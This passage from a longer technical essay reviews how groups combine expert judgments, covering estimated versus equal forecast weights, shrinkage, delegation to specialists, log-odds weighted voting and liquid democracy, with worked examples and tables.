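Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights would bring little gain even without it. Elliott and Liao estimate that, under favourable conditions, estimating weights for m forecasters from T past errors each raises the mean squared error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. With seven forecasters and 100 past errors, that is 6%. When they generated random correlations for seven equally precise forecasters, nearly all the potential gains were smaller than this. With 200 past errors, the increase from estimation still exceeded the potential gain in about 90% of cases.

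Elliott calculated the largest possible gain over equal weights for small groups of equally precise forecasters, ruling out negative correlations and negative weights. It is 11% of the best weights' mean squared error for three forecasters and 25% for four. The gain is this large only when two forecasters have uncorrelated errors and the best weights for everyone else are zero. If the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the gain for three forecasters drops below 5%. Most pairs in the survey had higher correlations.

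If weighting three forecasters offers a gain of 5%, estimating the weights requires more than 40 past errors from each forecaster to break even. Collecting 40 errors takes ten years with a quarterly survey and 40 years with Michigan's May forecasts for the coming fiscal year.

### Ignoring the correlations

The simplest way to reduce estimation error is to treat the experts' errors as independent, so the group doesn't have to estimate their correlations. Smith and Wallis support this common advice. In simulations, Claeskens and colleagues found that ignoring correlations kept most of the gain from weighting when the forecasts differed greatly in accuracy and avoided most of the loss when they didn't. In one case with forecasts of similar accuracy, the error variance was 1.032 with equal weights, 1.034 with weights that ignored the correlation and 1.067 with weights that used it.

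Estimating correlations does the most damage when they are high, so that is when a group has the most reason to ignore them. For two equally precise experts whose errors have a correlation of r, including the correlation in the calculation makes the standard deviation of the estimated weight about 1/(1 − r) times as large as it would be if the group ignored the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9 and 30 past errors, the standard deviation is about 0.40 if the group uses the correlation and 0.04 if it doesn't. The group's error variance is about 3.3% above the minimum in the first case and 0.03% above it in the second.

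Ignoring the correlation between experts works well because equal weights are right for equally precise experts. If one expert is much better and the correlation is high, ignoring it gives the worse expert too much weight, no matter how long the record is. As a compromise, Soule and colleagues proposed in 2024 estimating each expert's variance but assuming the same correlation for every pair. According to *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, this avoids estimating many parameters. A group of ten would need 11 numbers instead of 55.

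### Shrinking towards equal weights

A group can also mix the estimated weights with equal ones. If it puts a share λ on equal weights, each expert's weight becomes

λ/n + (1 − λ) × the estimated weight.

For two experts, let s be the standard deviation of the estimated weight and g the distance from the best weight to one half. If the estimated weight is right on average, the best share is

λ = s²/(s² + g²).

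With error variances of 1 and 2, g is 0.167. If s is also 0.167, the estimated weights and equal weights both give an error variance of 0.75, but weights halfway between them give 0.708. If s is 0.3, the estimated weights give 0.94, which is much worse than equal weights. They can still improve on a plain average, because moving about a quarter of the way from equal weights towards them lowers the error variance from 0.75 to 0.73.

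Choosing λ is difficult because the group doesn't know g. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, estimate the optimal weights in one period and choose λ to minimise the mean squared error in a later one. When the covariance matrix has equal row sums, the best weights are already equal, so λ makes no difference. They call this condition the "Golden Criterion" and say the literature had missed it, although Elliott derived it in 2011.

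In a test on forecasts of US share returns above Treasury bills, using 13 economic and financial predictors from 1996 to 2019, the method reduced the squared error of one-month forecasts by up to 5.41% compared with forecasting the historical average. Estimated optimal weights and equal weights each did worse than the historical average at one month. The chosen λ was usually close to 1 for one-month forecasts and fell as the horizon lengthened. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the optimal weights that correct for bias or favour recent data did best. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024, the method still did best at one month, but the gains were smaller.

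Equal weights are not the only possible target. Su, Guo and Zhang's method in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* shrinks towards weights based on past accuracy. It chooses non-negative weights that make

the sum of wᵢ²(xᵢ − c)² + λ × the sum of (wᵢ − sᵢ)²

as small as possible in its simplest version, where xᵢ is an expert's current estimate, c the centre of the group's estimates and sᵢ the weight that the expert's record suggests. An expert who is far from the others today therefore loses weight, but less so with a strong record.

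The method beat the benchmarks on Walmart sales and on the US forecasters' survey, where the group of experts changes over time. It did consistently well when current estimates and past records had similar influence. However, it can give too little weight to an expert who disagrees with the others because of valuable private information. Using past records partly corrects this, but only if the expert has been right before.

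*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial series to avoid estimating weights from a short record. Each series mixes exponential smoothing and Box-Jenkins processes in a known, randomly chosen proportion, so the network can learn to recover the right weight without fitting either model. This approach suits statistical models because a computer can simulate their behaviour, which would be much harder to do for human experts.

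### Ruling out negative weights

Forbidding negative weights helps because it limits how far off the estimated weights can be. If two equally precise experts again have an error correlation of 0.9 and 30 past errors, the best weight for each is 0.5, but the covariance formula gives one of them a negative weight about 21% of the time. Setting that weight to 0 and the other to 1 removes about a third of the extra error.

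With two experts, setting a negative weight to zero gives the other expert all the weight, which amounts to delegation. The group in this example would delegate about one time in five, even though neither expert is better. So when a combination method relies on one person, that isn't necessarily evidence of the person's skill.

Elliott and Liao compared several remedies in simulations with 100 past errors. The table shows the mean squared errors for seven equally precise forecasters. Each figure includes the variance of an unpredictable shock, which is 1, and any single forecaster has a mean squared error of 2.

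| Method | Random correlations, best weights not negative | Random correlations, best weights may be negative | Only two forecasters worth including |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, if known | 1.404 | 1.313 | 1.500 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 1.495 | 1.398 | 1.596 |
| Equal weights | 1.427 | 1.469 | 1.715 |
| Inverse mean squared errors | 1.428 | 1.470 | 1.715 |
| Shrinkage towards equal weights | 1.426 | 1.464 | 1.689 |
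| Average of the best past subset | 1.464 | 1.465 | 1.528 |

Equal weights do much better than estimated optimal weights in the first column of the table and worse in the other two. The estimated weights are allowed to be negative, and banning negative weights would have removed part of their advantage in the second column, where negative weights reflect real information. Shrinkage gives almost the same results as equal weights in every column, which suggests that this version shrinks too far. Averaging the subset that did best in the past is a sensible compromise if a few forecasters have information that the others lack, but it loses some accuracy if all forecasters should get similar weights.

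The simulations can't show how well the methods deal with differences in precision, because all the forecasters are equally precise. Weighting by inverse mean squared error therefore gives almost equal weights. Delegation also looks as bad as possible, because there is no better forecaster to choose. Every method in the table beats a single forecaster by at least 14%, even those that estimate weights badly.

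### Correcting the combined forecast

If a group's estimates keep missing in the same direction, adjusting the combined estimate may help more than improving the weights. One such adjustment adds a fraction of the last error to the next forecast. It had improved Bates and Granger's airline forecasts, and Liu and Vasnev applied it to a much larger set of data.

The forecasts came from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and covered unemployment, real gross domestic product, industrial production and consumer prices. Correcting the plain average often made it considerably more accurate. Estimated optimal weights performed poorly on new data without the correction but became competitive once it was applied.

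A fixed fraction of about one half was a good starting point in the survey data. In simulations, estimating the fraction from past errors sometimes did worse than fixing it, much as estimated weights can do worse than equal ones. When the forecasters' errors suddenly became less persistent, the fixed fraction raised the mean squared error by 11% compared with no correction, and the estimated fraction raised it by 21%. When the errors became more persistent, the fixed fraction lowered the mean squared error by 45% and the estimated one by 38%. Groups should therefore correct their forecasts only if one error reliably predicts the next.

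The last error also has to be recent. The benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, so the method would probably do little to improve Michigan's budget forecasts. When the state's forecasters met in May 2026 to agree on revenue for fiscal year 2027, they could know full-year errors only through fiscal year 2025.

Liu and Vasnev show that the same correction applies to individual forecasts as well as combinations, so a group that delegates can use it too. Comparing a corrected average with a representative's uncorrected estimate would therefore exaggerate the benefit of averaging.

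## Sending each question to the closest specialist

So far each expert has had a single error variance, which is reasonable if a group's questions are all alike, but often they aren't. The innovation boards of drug companies, for example, include specialists in different classes of treatment, and Böttcher and Klingebiel note that these specialists judge proposals in their own class more accurately. The most precise member then changes from one proposal to the next, and so do the minimum-variance weights. A fixed representative has to answer many questions outside their own field, so case-by-case delegation is the stronger alternative to weighting here.

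### Projects and experts on a line

In *Organizational Decision Making*, Csaszar and Eggers model a firm that wants to estimate each project's true quality. Each project has a type, which is its position on a line, and experts have positions on the same line. The experts' estimates are unbiased, and the standard deviation of an expert's noise equals the distance between the expert and the project.

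Böttcher and Klingebiel kept the original parameter values. Every type between 0 and 10 is equally likely, and so is every quality between −5 and 5. The firm has three experts, at 5 − β, 5 and 5 + β, where β is its knowledge breadth. At a breadth of 0 all three are identical generalists, and at a breadth of 5 the firm has one generalist and a specialist at each end of the scale. The fixed representative is the expert at 5.

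In the original model, delegation to specialists worked best when the experts were diverse, the firm could delegate accurately, and its knowledge matched what its environment required. Otherwise, voting or averaging could be best, depending on the breadth of the firm's knowledge.

Suppose a project has type 2 and the experts are at 5/3, 5 and 25/3 (a breadth of 10/3). Their distances from the project are 1/3, 3 and 19/3, so their error variances are 0.111, 9 and 40.1.

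| Rule | Weights on the experts at 5/3, 5 and 25/3 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed representative | 0, 1, 0 | 9 |
| Equal weighting | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5.47 |
| Closest expert | 1, 0, 0 | 0.111 |
| Minimum-variance weights | 0.985, 0.012, 0.003 | 0.109 |

The last two rules give nearly the same result because each weight is inversely proportional to the squared distance. The next-closest expert is nine times as far away as the closest, so the closest gets 81 times the weight. The plain average does better than the fixed representative, but it gives a third of the weight to an expert whose typical error is larger than half the quality scale.

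A project between two specialists gives a different result. If the type is 10/3, the first two experts are 5/3 away and the third is 5 away. Delegating to either of the closest two gives an error variance of 2.78, while the best weights, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05, give 1.32. Asking both of the closest experts instead of one halves the firm's error variance.

### How much breadth helps

The next table averages the error variance over all project types from 0 to 10.

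| Knowledge breadth | Fixed representative | Equal weighting | Closest expert | Minimum-variance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.33 | 2.78 | 8.33 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 8.33 | 3.00 | 4.28 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 8.33 | 3.67 | 1.93 | 1.38 |
| 10/3 | 8.33 | 5.25 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 2.08 | 1.42 |

The column for equal weighting follows from a short calculation. An expert at 5 has a mean squared distance of 100/12, or 8.33, from the projects, and an expert at 5 − β or 5 + β has 8.33 + β². The three add up to 25 + 2β², and averaging divides this sum by nine. Breadth therefore always makes the plain average less accurate, because it moves two experts away from the typical project, and equal weights don't let the firm rely more on each expert for the projects they judge well.

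Delegation becomes more accurate than the plain average at a breadth of about 1.4, but it never matches the minimum-variance weights. Even at a breadth of 10/3, its error variance is 32% higher than theirs, although the difference is less than 2% on the type 2 project. Most of the 32% gap comes from projects that lie between two specialists.

In this model, the fixed representative is no more accurate than guessing a quality of 0 for every project. Both have a mean squared error of 8.33, which is the variance of the qualities. This result depends on how fast noise grows with distance, which the model sets at one unit of noise for each step along the scale. A real generalist may lose accuracy more slowly outside their own field.

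Ge and colleagues worked out the best breadth for delegation. With N experts, the firm should divide the scale into N equal parts and have one expert in the middle of each, so that every project is within 5/N of the nearest expert. The best breadth is then 5 − 5/N, which is 10/3 for three experts, 4 for five and 30/7 (about 4.3) for seven. If the breadth is larger, some of the experts' knowledge falls outside the range of projects and the firm never uses it.

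With this spacing, delegation has an average error variance of 8.33/N², while the plain average of N generalists at 5 has an error variance of 8.33/N. Five well-placed specialists, each used only in their own part of the scale, therefore have a fifth of the error variance of five averaged generalists. This is a strong argument for specialisation, as long as the firm can tell which specialist each project belongs to.

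### From better estimates to better choices

Firms and governments usually want estimates in order to choose between projects. Ge and colleagues start with two projects worth 1 and 2 and a budget that covers only one of them. If the group's estimates have error variances of V₁ and V₂, the group picks the better project with probability

Φ(1/√(V₁ + V₂)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The 1 in the numerator is the difference between the projects' values. For example, suppose the projects have types 2 and 6 and the three experts again have a breadth of 10/3. The fixed representative picks the better project 62% of the time, the plain average 64%, the closest experts 83% and minimum-variance weights 85%.

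Over all types, the fixed representative gets an expected value of 1.626. Since the projects are worth 1 and 2, the representative picks the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Averaging the estimates of three groups with no spread in their expertise gives 1.700, while five groups give 1.744 and seven give 1.776. These groups know nothing that the representative doesn't know, so the whole improvement comes from averaging out their noise. The improvement shrinks as the spread in their expertise grows, and beyond some spread the plain average does worse than the representative.

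Ge and colleagues then compared twelve rules on 30 projects worth 1, 2, 3, up to 30. In one version, every project costs 1 and the budget is 15, so the best possible selection is worth 345 and a random one averages 232.5. In another, the most valuable projects are the cheapest. The twelve rules were the four in the tables above, the median, two averages that limit the influence of extreme estimates, yes-or-no voting, and four rules that first convert each group's estimates into ranks or standardised scores.

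Minimum-variance weighting came first and case-by-case delegation a close second in both the three-group and nine-group versions. The order stayed the same when Ge and colleagues quadrupled the noise in the three-group version. Quadrupling the noise doesn't change the minimum-variance weights, which depend only on the ratios between the variances.

It is not very surprising that weighting comes first, since delegation is one of the weightings available to the group. With two projects, the formula above guarantees that the best weights also lead to the best choices, because lower variance always raises the chance of picking the better project. With 30 projects, the evidence that weighting yields more total value comes from the simulations. Their more informative results are how small weighting's lead over delegation is and how far both are ahead of rules that ignore expertise.

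Böttcher and Klingebiel had three agents choose 10 or 30 out of 100 projects and compared a fixed representative, case-by-case delegation, voting, averaging and summed rankings, but not minimum-variance weights. With summed rankings, each agent ranks all the projects and gives each one a point for every project ranked below it, and the firm funds the projects with the most points. This method was best below a breadth of about 2. Above that, delegation was best, and it came close to the theoretical maximum at intermediate breadths.

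Rankings do well because they limit the effect of a single bad estimate. Böttcher and Klingebiel give an example in which three agents judge projects with true qualities of 3, 2 and 1. Two agents rank the best project first, with estimates of 7.1 and 4.4, but the third rates it −11.7, so its average falls just below zero. Averaging therefore selects the second-best project, which all three agents rate 2.0, while summing the rankings selects the best. When identical agents had to choose ten projects, summed rankings included the best project in about 63% of simulations, compared with about 58% for averaging.

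Weighting the agents differently would not have helped in that example, because all three stand at the same position. They are equally imprecise on each project, so the minimum-variance weights are equal. The firm's problem is that some projects are far from everyone's field, which makes the estimates of those projects noisier. It could deal with this by moving the noisier estimates towards the average quality before comparing projects, but none of the rules in the simulation does so.

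Summed rankings also lose their advantage when projects differ in cost. Ge and colleagues give an example with no estimation error, in which three projects are worth 10, 2 and 1 and cost 0.1, 1 and 0.9. With a budget of 1, the firm should fund the first and third, for a total of 11. If it uses ranking points, it funds only the second, for a total of 2, because the ranks don't reflect how much better the first project is. In the version of their simulation where more valuable projects cost less, rankings were among the worst rules.

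### When a project goes to the wrong expert

Böttcher and Klingebiel measure mistakes in case-by-case delegation with a parameter r, the probability that the firm assigns a project to one of its three experts at random. A random assignment is right a third of the time, so the share of projects that reach the right expert is 1 − 2r/3. When the firm could fund only 10 projects, delegation had lost most of its advantage over summed rankings at r = 0.2, even though 87% of projects reached the right expert. Mistakes mattered less when the firm could fund 30 projects.

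Delegation is so sensitive to mismatches because a misplaced project often goes to someone whose expertise is very far from it. At a breadth of 10/3, the closest expert has an average error variance of 0.93, compared with 15.7 for a randomly chosen one. Delegation therefore beats the plain average on mean squared error only if r is below 0.29, meaning at least 81% of projects reach the right expert. Böttcher and Klingebiel think that firms often mismatch innovative projects and experts, since innovation by definition covers new ground, but they acknowledge that field studies can hardly measure how often this happens.

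Ge and colleagues added an information error to both of their leading rules. With probability r, delegation sends the project to a random group, while weighting falls back on the plain average. Both rules performed worse as r increased, but delegation declined much more. The researchers concluded that weighting is safer because it can't do worse than the plain average, even when the group can't identify expertise accurately.

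That conclusion depends on how they defined failure. A group that falls back on the plain average has noticed that it doesn't know who the experts are. A delegating group that noticed this could also use the average, and a weighting group that didn't notice would give its large weight to the wrong person. The table shows all four combinations of method and awareness for the type 2 project, with r = 0.5.

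| What happens when the information is wrong | Closest expert | Minimum-variance weights |
|---|---|---|
| The group uses the plain average | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| The group gives the roles or weights to random experts | 8.26 | 8.02 |

Ge and colleagues' test compares the bottom left figure with the top right one. If both rules fail in the same way, they hardly differ on this project, because the weights are already so close to delegation.

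A more natural mistake is to misjudge the project's field. Suppose the true type is still 2, but the firm believes it is 3 or 4 and chooses its expert or weights accordingly.

| Type the firm believes | Closest expert | Minimum-variance weights | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 5.47 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 5.47 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 5.96 | 5.47 |

If the firm believes the type is 3, the expert at 5/3 still looks closest, so delegation is unaffected, but the weights shift towards the expert at 5 and the error variance of weighting rises eightfold. If the firm believes the type is 4, it delegates to the expert at 5. Weighting then does better than delegation but worse than the plain average. Delegation can therefore be more robust than weighting as long as the mistake is too small to change which expert looks closest.

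A firm that knows how often it makes mistakes should account for them when weighting its experts. Suppose r is 0.2 and the firm can't tell its other two experts apart. Giving the apparent specialist all the weight on the type 2 project gives an expected error variance of 3.37. Weights of about 0.77 for the apparent specialist and 0.11 for each of the others reduce it to 2.60. If r were zero, the best weight on the specialist would be 0.985, so the other experts should get much more weight when there is even a fairly small chance of a mistake.

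### Projects outside everyone's field

Firms sometimes face projects that none of their experts understands well. Böttcher and Klingebiel mention the shift from analogue to digital photography, which made some of Polaroid's expertise less useful for choosing projects. If a project has type 20 and the experts stand at 5/3, 5 and 25/3, the closest expert is more than 11 units away. Delegating to that expert gives an error variance of 136, while the plain average gives 77 and the best weights, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, give 68. When all the experts are far from a project, their distances are proportionally similar, so the best weights become more equal and delegation discards most of the available information.

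The simulations support the same conclusion. When Böttcher and Klingebiel moved the range of project types from 0–10 to 5–15, even delegation without mistakes outperformed summed rankings only when breadth reached about 5. The breadth required increased as the types moved further from the experts.

A larger crowd can make up for a lack of specialists. In the original range of types, the plain average overtook delegation to three well-placed experts once the crowd had about 15 members, and summed rankings did so at about 13. Voting needed 45 members to compete at every breadth. The error variances give a similar threshold for the average, which has an error variance of 0.90 with 14 experts of breadth 10/3, just below the 0.93 for delegation to three. Crowds of this size are feasible, since IBM had 25 employees review projects in one of its programmes, although not all of them evaluated every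 project.

This comparison is a little unfair to delegation, however, because only the crowd includes the extra experts. If the firm sent each project to the closest of the same 14 experts, the error variance would be about 0.32. The crowd's advantage is that the firm doesn't have to work out which expert is closest to each project.

Delegation also takes less work, because 100 projects need 100 evaluations instead of the 300 needed if three experts judge them all. Böttcher and Klingebiel accept that delegation can make sense for organisations that struggle to afford coordinating more decision makers. Querbes, Bleda and Healey (2021), in *Costs of collective wisdom*, examined how an organisation's resources affect the way it combines its members' information.

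### If experts share errors or favour their own field

All three models assume that experts make independent errors. Correlated errors would favor delegation on projects with an obvious specialist. On the type 2 project, the closest expert's standard deviation is one ninth of the next expert's, so if weights cannot be negative, a correlation of 0.11 between the specialist's errors and each colleague's is enough to make delegation optimal.

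The models also assume that experts make no errors on a project exactly in their own field, but real specialists do, especially about new products. Suppose we add independent noise with a variance of 4 to every expert's estimate on every project. On the type 2 project, the closest expert then has an error variance of 4.11, compared with 2.92 for the best weights and 6.80 for the plain average. Delegation's error variance is 41% above the minimum, up from less than 2% without the noise. Delegation may therefore have come a close second in Ge and colleagues' simulations largely because the models assume specialists are nearly perfect.

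Specialists might also overrate projects in their own field. On the type 2 project without the extra noise, the plain average would be more accurate only if the closest expert overrated the project by more than about 2.5 units, a quarter of the quality scale. Minimum-variance weights based on noise alone would offer almost no protection against this bias, because they give the closest expert 98.5% of the weight.

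The same is true of deliberate exaggeration, which the models rule out by assuming that experts are sincere. An expert who overstates a project's quality by 3 units raises the group's estimate by 3 under delegation, by 2.96 under minimum-variance weighting and by only 1 under equal weighting. Ge and colleagues recognise that delegation requires more trust than weighting because the group ignores everyone else's estimate. But on projects with a clear specialist, minimum-variance weighting requires almost as much. Böttcher and Klingebiel argue that summing rankings leaves little room for such manipulation because agents do best by ranking projects in their true order of preference, whereas under averaging they can inflate the figures for their favourites.

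### Experts who want to look competent

The models also assume that an expert's noise does not depend on how the group uses the estimate. Real experts decide how much work to put in, and they may not want to admit that a question is outside their field. Fehrler and Janas (2021), in *Delegation to a Group*, studied both problems in a laboratory experiment with 324 participants. They use "delegation" to mean handing a decision to a committee of experts rather than consulting the experts one by one, so their results concern how to organise several experts, not whether to rely on one.

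A decision maker had to guess whether a jar was red or blue, with help from two experts. Each expert had a 50% chance of being competent. A competent expert could pay to learn the colour for certain, while an incompetent one who paid learned it only 10% of the time. The experts' earnings depended on how likely an observer thought they were to be competent, and they earned nothing for a correct decision. The observer saw either their individual advice or the committee's decision.

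The experts were more honest with each other than with the decision maker. Those who didn't know the colour admitted it in 78% of their messages to the other committee member, but in only 36% of their messages to the decision maker. An uninformed expert who guesses can contradict one who knows the answer, and the decision maker can't tell the two apart. This is a problem for case-by-case delegation, which works only if the group can find out who knows what. A group might do better to let its experts work out among themselves who knows the answer before it chooses one of them, although Fehrler and Janas did not test that.

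Effort moved in the opposite direction, but only a little. When information cost 30 points, 70% of competent experts bought it if the decision maker consulted them individually, and 60% bought it in a committee. Fehrler and Janas had predicted 100% and 0%. A committee member has less reason to buy information, because the other member may already know the answer and both share the credit for it. Judging by the ratings that observers actually gave, information was worth about 27 points to a competent expert consulted individually and about 15 to one in a committee. Most competent experts therefore paid more for it than it was worth to them in both settings.

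The loss of effort was too small to cancel the benefit of having two people. A lone expert who bought information as often as the individually consulted ones did would have a 35% chance of being competent and informed. In a committee of two, the chance that at least one member was competent and informed is 51%, even at the lower rate of buying. Committees made more correct decisions than individual consultation did when information was free and when it cost 30 points, but the difference at 10 points was not significant.

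A lone expert would do better than the average of numerical estimates from n equally precise, independent experts only if sharing responsibility made each expert's error variance more than n times as large. That seems unlikely in a group of ten, but it might happen with two people who each leave the work to the other.

Given the choice, however, only 25% to 37% of decision makers in the experiment handed the decision to the committee, depending on the cost of information. Some wrote afterwards that they wanted to keep control. But in another version, where the committee only gave advice and the decision maker had the final say, 54% still preferred to consult the experts separately, even though decision makers who received a committee's recommendation followed it 98.5% of the time.

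## Yes-or-no questions: weighted votes, one expert and delegated votes

Many questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or, in Fehrler and Janas's study, what colour a jar is. When estimates are numerical, a group can average them so that one that is too high offsets one that is too low. On a yes-or-no question it has to pick one answer, so accuracy here means the probability of picking the right one.

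Inverse-variance weights, which suit independent numerical estimates, give strange results for votes. If a correct vote counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the vote of someone who is right with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Someone who votes by tossing a coin would then get 36% as much weight as an expert who is right 90% of the time, although a coin toss contains no information. Someone who is right only 10% of the time would get as much weight as the expert.

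### Log-odds weights

Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and the voters make independent errors. Voter i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is correct. If the correct answer is yes, the probability of the observed votes is the product of pᵢ for everyone who voted yes and 1 − pᵢ for everyone who voted no. If the correct answer is no, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ swap places. The ratio of the first probability to the second is the product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) for each yes voter and (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ for each no voter.

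The group should choose yes if this ratio is above 1, which means that the yes voters' odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed those of the no voters. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so each vote gets a weight of

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

and the group picks the side with the larger total.

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) showed that no other rule is right more often under these assumptions. The result is older than either article. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) calls it in effect a restatement of Bayes' theorem and cites a 1961 dissertation on making digital systems more reliable.

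| Chance of being right | Weight | Opposing 60% voters needed to outweigh this person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | – |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 8 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 12 |

Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is more likely to be right. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, think this makes sense for a sensor that has drifted until it is reliably wrong, but hope that jurors and peer reviewers are never that bad.

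The rule changes slightly if one answer is more likely beforehand or one kind of mistake costs more. The group should then choose yes if

(yes weights) − (no weights) + ln(prior odds of yes) + ln(cost of a wrong no / cost of a wrong yes) > 0.

Suppose nine out of ten applicants repay their loans, but an expert who is right 90% of the time says that a particular applicant won't. The prior odds add 2.20 for repayment and the expert's vote subtracts 2.20, so repayment and default are equally likely. If a bad loan costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good customer, the last term is −1.39 and the bank should refuse the loan. Shapley and Grofman note that unequal prior odds call for a special majority but don't change any voter's weight. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) extends the analysis to decision makers with different preferences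 and biases.

A voter may also be better at recognising one answer than the other, in which case their yes and no votes need different weights. For example, a loan officer who spots 70% of bad loans and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones should get a weight of ln(0.70/0.05), or 2.64, for a vote to reject, but only ln(0.95/0.30), or 1.15, for a vote to approve.

### When one expert should decide alone

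If everyone is right more than half the time, the best voter should decide alone when her weight exceeds the sum of all the others:

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ.

Equivalently, her odds of being right must exceed the product of everyone else's.

Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. The expert's weight is 2.20 and the others have a combined weight of 1.62, so she should decide even if all four disagree with her. When they do, she still has a 64% chance of being right. The group is right 90% of the time if she decides, compared with 79% under a simple majority vote.

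With six voters at 60%, the others' combined weight is 2.43, so the expert should no longer decide alone. But the group should overrule her only if all six oppose her, which happens less than 1% of the time, so the optimal rule raises the group's accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%. A simple majority of the seven is still right only 79% of the time. Without the expert, a simple majority would need about 40 people at 60% to match her accuracy.

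The case for delegation is therefore stronger for votes than for numerical estimates. With the best weights, every unbiased, independent estimate improves an average, but an independent vote does not improve accuracy if it can never change the decision. For example, two people who are each right 70% of the time are no more accurate together than either is alone, because they have no way to settle a disagreement.

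A small change in one member's ability can change which decision rule is best for the group. Nitzan and Paroush give the example of a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. If the three are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best of them should decide alone, because her odds of being right, 2.33, exceed the product of the others' odds, 1.83. Shapley and Grofman use the same three figures, then raise the first to 65%. The product of the other two members' odds rises to 2.79, so simple majority voting becomes the best rule. It is right 71.9% of the time, compared with 70% for the best member.

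Weights between these extremes can be useful when a group has more than one strong member. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The best rule follows the two experts when they agree and the majority of the other three when the experts disagree. It is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for one expert and 87.7% for simple majority voting.

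*Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) reports how often each rule is best in simulations by Nitzan and Paroush, where each member's chance of being right is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Letting the best member decide alone was optimal in 67.5% of groups of three, 37.3% of groups of four and 19.9% of groups of five. Berend and Sapir cite an upper bound that puts this share below 0.4% for groups of ten. Simple majority voting was optimal in 32.5% of groups of three but only 2.2% of groups of five. They warn that these figures don't show which rule is right more often. In the group with six voters at 60%, for instance, letting the expert decide isn't optimal, but it is far better than a majority vote.

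### Weights that are roughly right

Groups rarely know each member's exact chance of being right, but mistakes in the weights often do little harm. A mistake matters only if it changes which combinations of voters can win, so the group's accuracy changes in steps as the weights change.

Abramowitz and colleagues illustrate this with five reviewers who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. With the correct weights, the best reviewer decides alone and is right 90% of the time, while simple majority voting is right 82% of the time. If a chair who is right only 60% of the time, no more often than the weakest reviewers, sets the weights by how often each reviewer would agree with him, he gives the best reviewer a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20. But he underrates the others too, so they can outvote her only if all four oppose her. The group is still right 89.8% of the time, nearly as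 often as under the optimal rule, although the chair would have to be right more than 96.2% of the time to find that rule.

A group that doesn't know the correct answers can estimate each member's ability from how often that member agrees with the majority. Grofman and colleagues suggest weighting each member's vote in proportion to that rate minus one half. Like other measures based on agreement, this fails if the voters copy one another.

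### When votes stop being independent

The case for majority voting in large groups rests on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If everyone votes independently and is right with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Grofman and colleagues show that a little copying can remove this advantage. Suppose everyone in a large group, including an opinion leader, is right 60% of the time, but each of the others has a 20% chance of following the leader. If the leader is wrong, only 80% of the others vote independently and 60% of those are right, so the correct answer gets 48% of the votes. The majority therefore always sides with the leader, and the group is right only 60% of the time. In this example, the leader decides the result once more than one sixth of the voters follow.

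Log-odds weights don't correct for such copying. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs that are independent of one another, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting the blocs by the log-odds of their accuracy. Three people who always vote the same way because they read the same report would then count as one voter.

Liquid democracy lets each voter either vote independently or pass their vote to someone else, who can then pass on all the votes they hold. The German Pirate Party adopted a platform for this in 2010, and some blockchain organisations make decisions this way. Voters choose their own delegates, so the group doesn't have to agree on a representative, but it can still end up with one. *Der Spiegel* reported that one member of the Pirate Party, a linguistics professor, had collected so many votes that his own was "like a decree".

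### Can passing votes to better-informed people do harm?

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, studied this question under the assumption, which favours delegation, that people pass their votes only to someone they know who is more likely to be right than they are. In their simplest example, everyone knows the same person, who is right 80% of the time, and everyone else is right two thirds of the time. If everyone votes, a large group is almost certain to be right, but if the others all pass their votes to that person, the group is right only 80% of the time.

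This follows from the log-odds rule. The better-informed person's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and each of the others' are 2 to 1, so two opponents balance her. Delegation and majority voting therefore do equally well in a group of three. In a group of five, majority voting is right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for delegation.

Kahng and colleagues then asked whether a more careful rule could avoid such losses. They considered local rules, in which each person decides whether to delegate based only on whom they know and which of those people are better informed. A good rule should improve on direct voting by some fixed amount in at least some large groups, and its losses in other groups should shrink towards zero as the groups grow. They proved that no local rule does both.

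A delegation rule can help only if someone delegates, so the proof supposes that a person with k better-informed acquaintances sometimes does. Kahng and colleagues build a large network in which many people share the same k better-informed acquaintances. They add unconnected voters, chosen so that direct voting almost always produces a correct but narrow majority. When enough people delegate, the remaining independent votes fall just short of a majority, so the group is wrong whenever all k delegates are wrong. If each delegate is right with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

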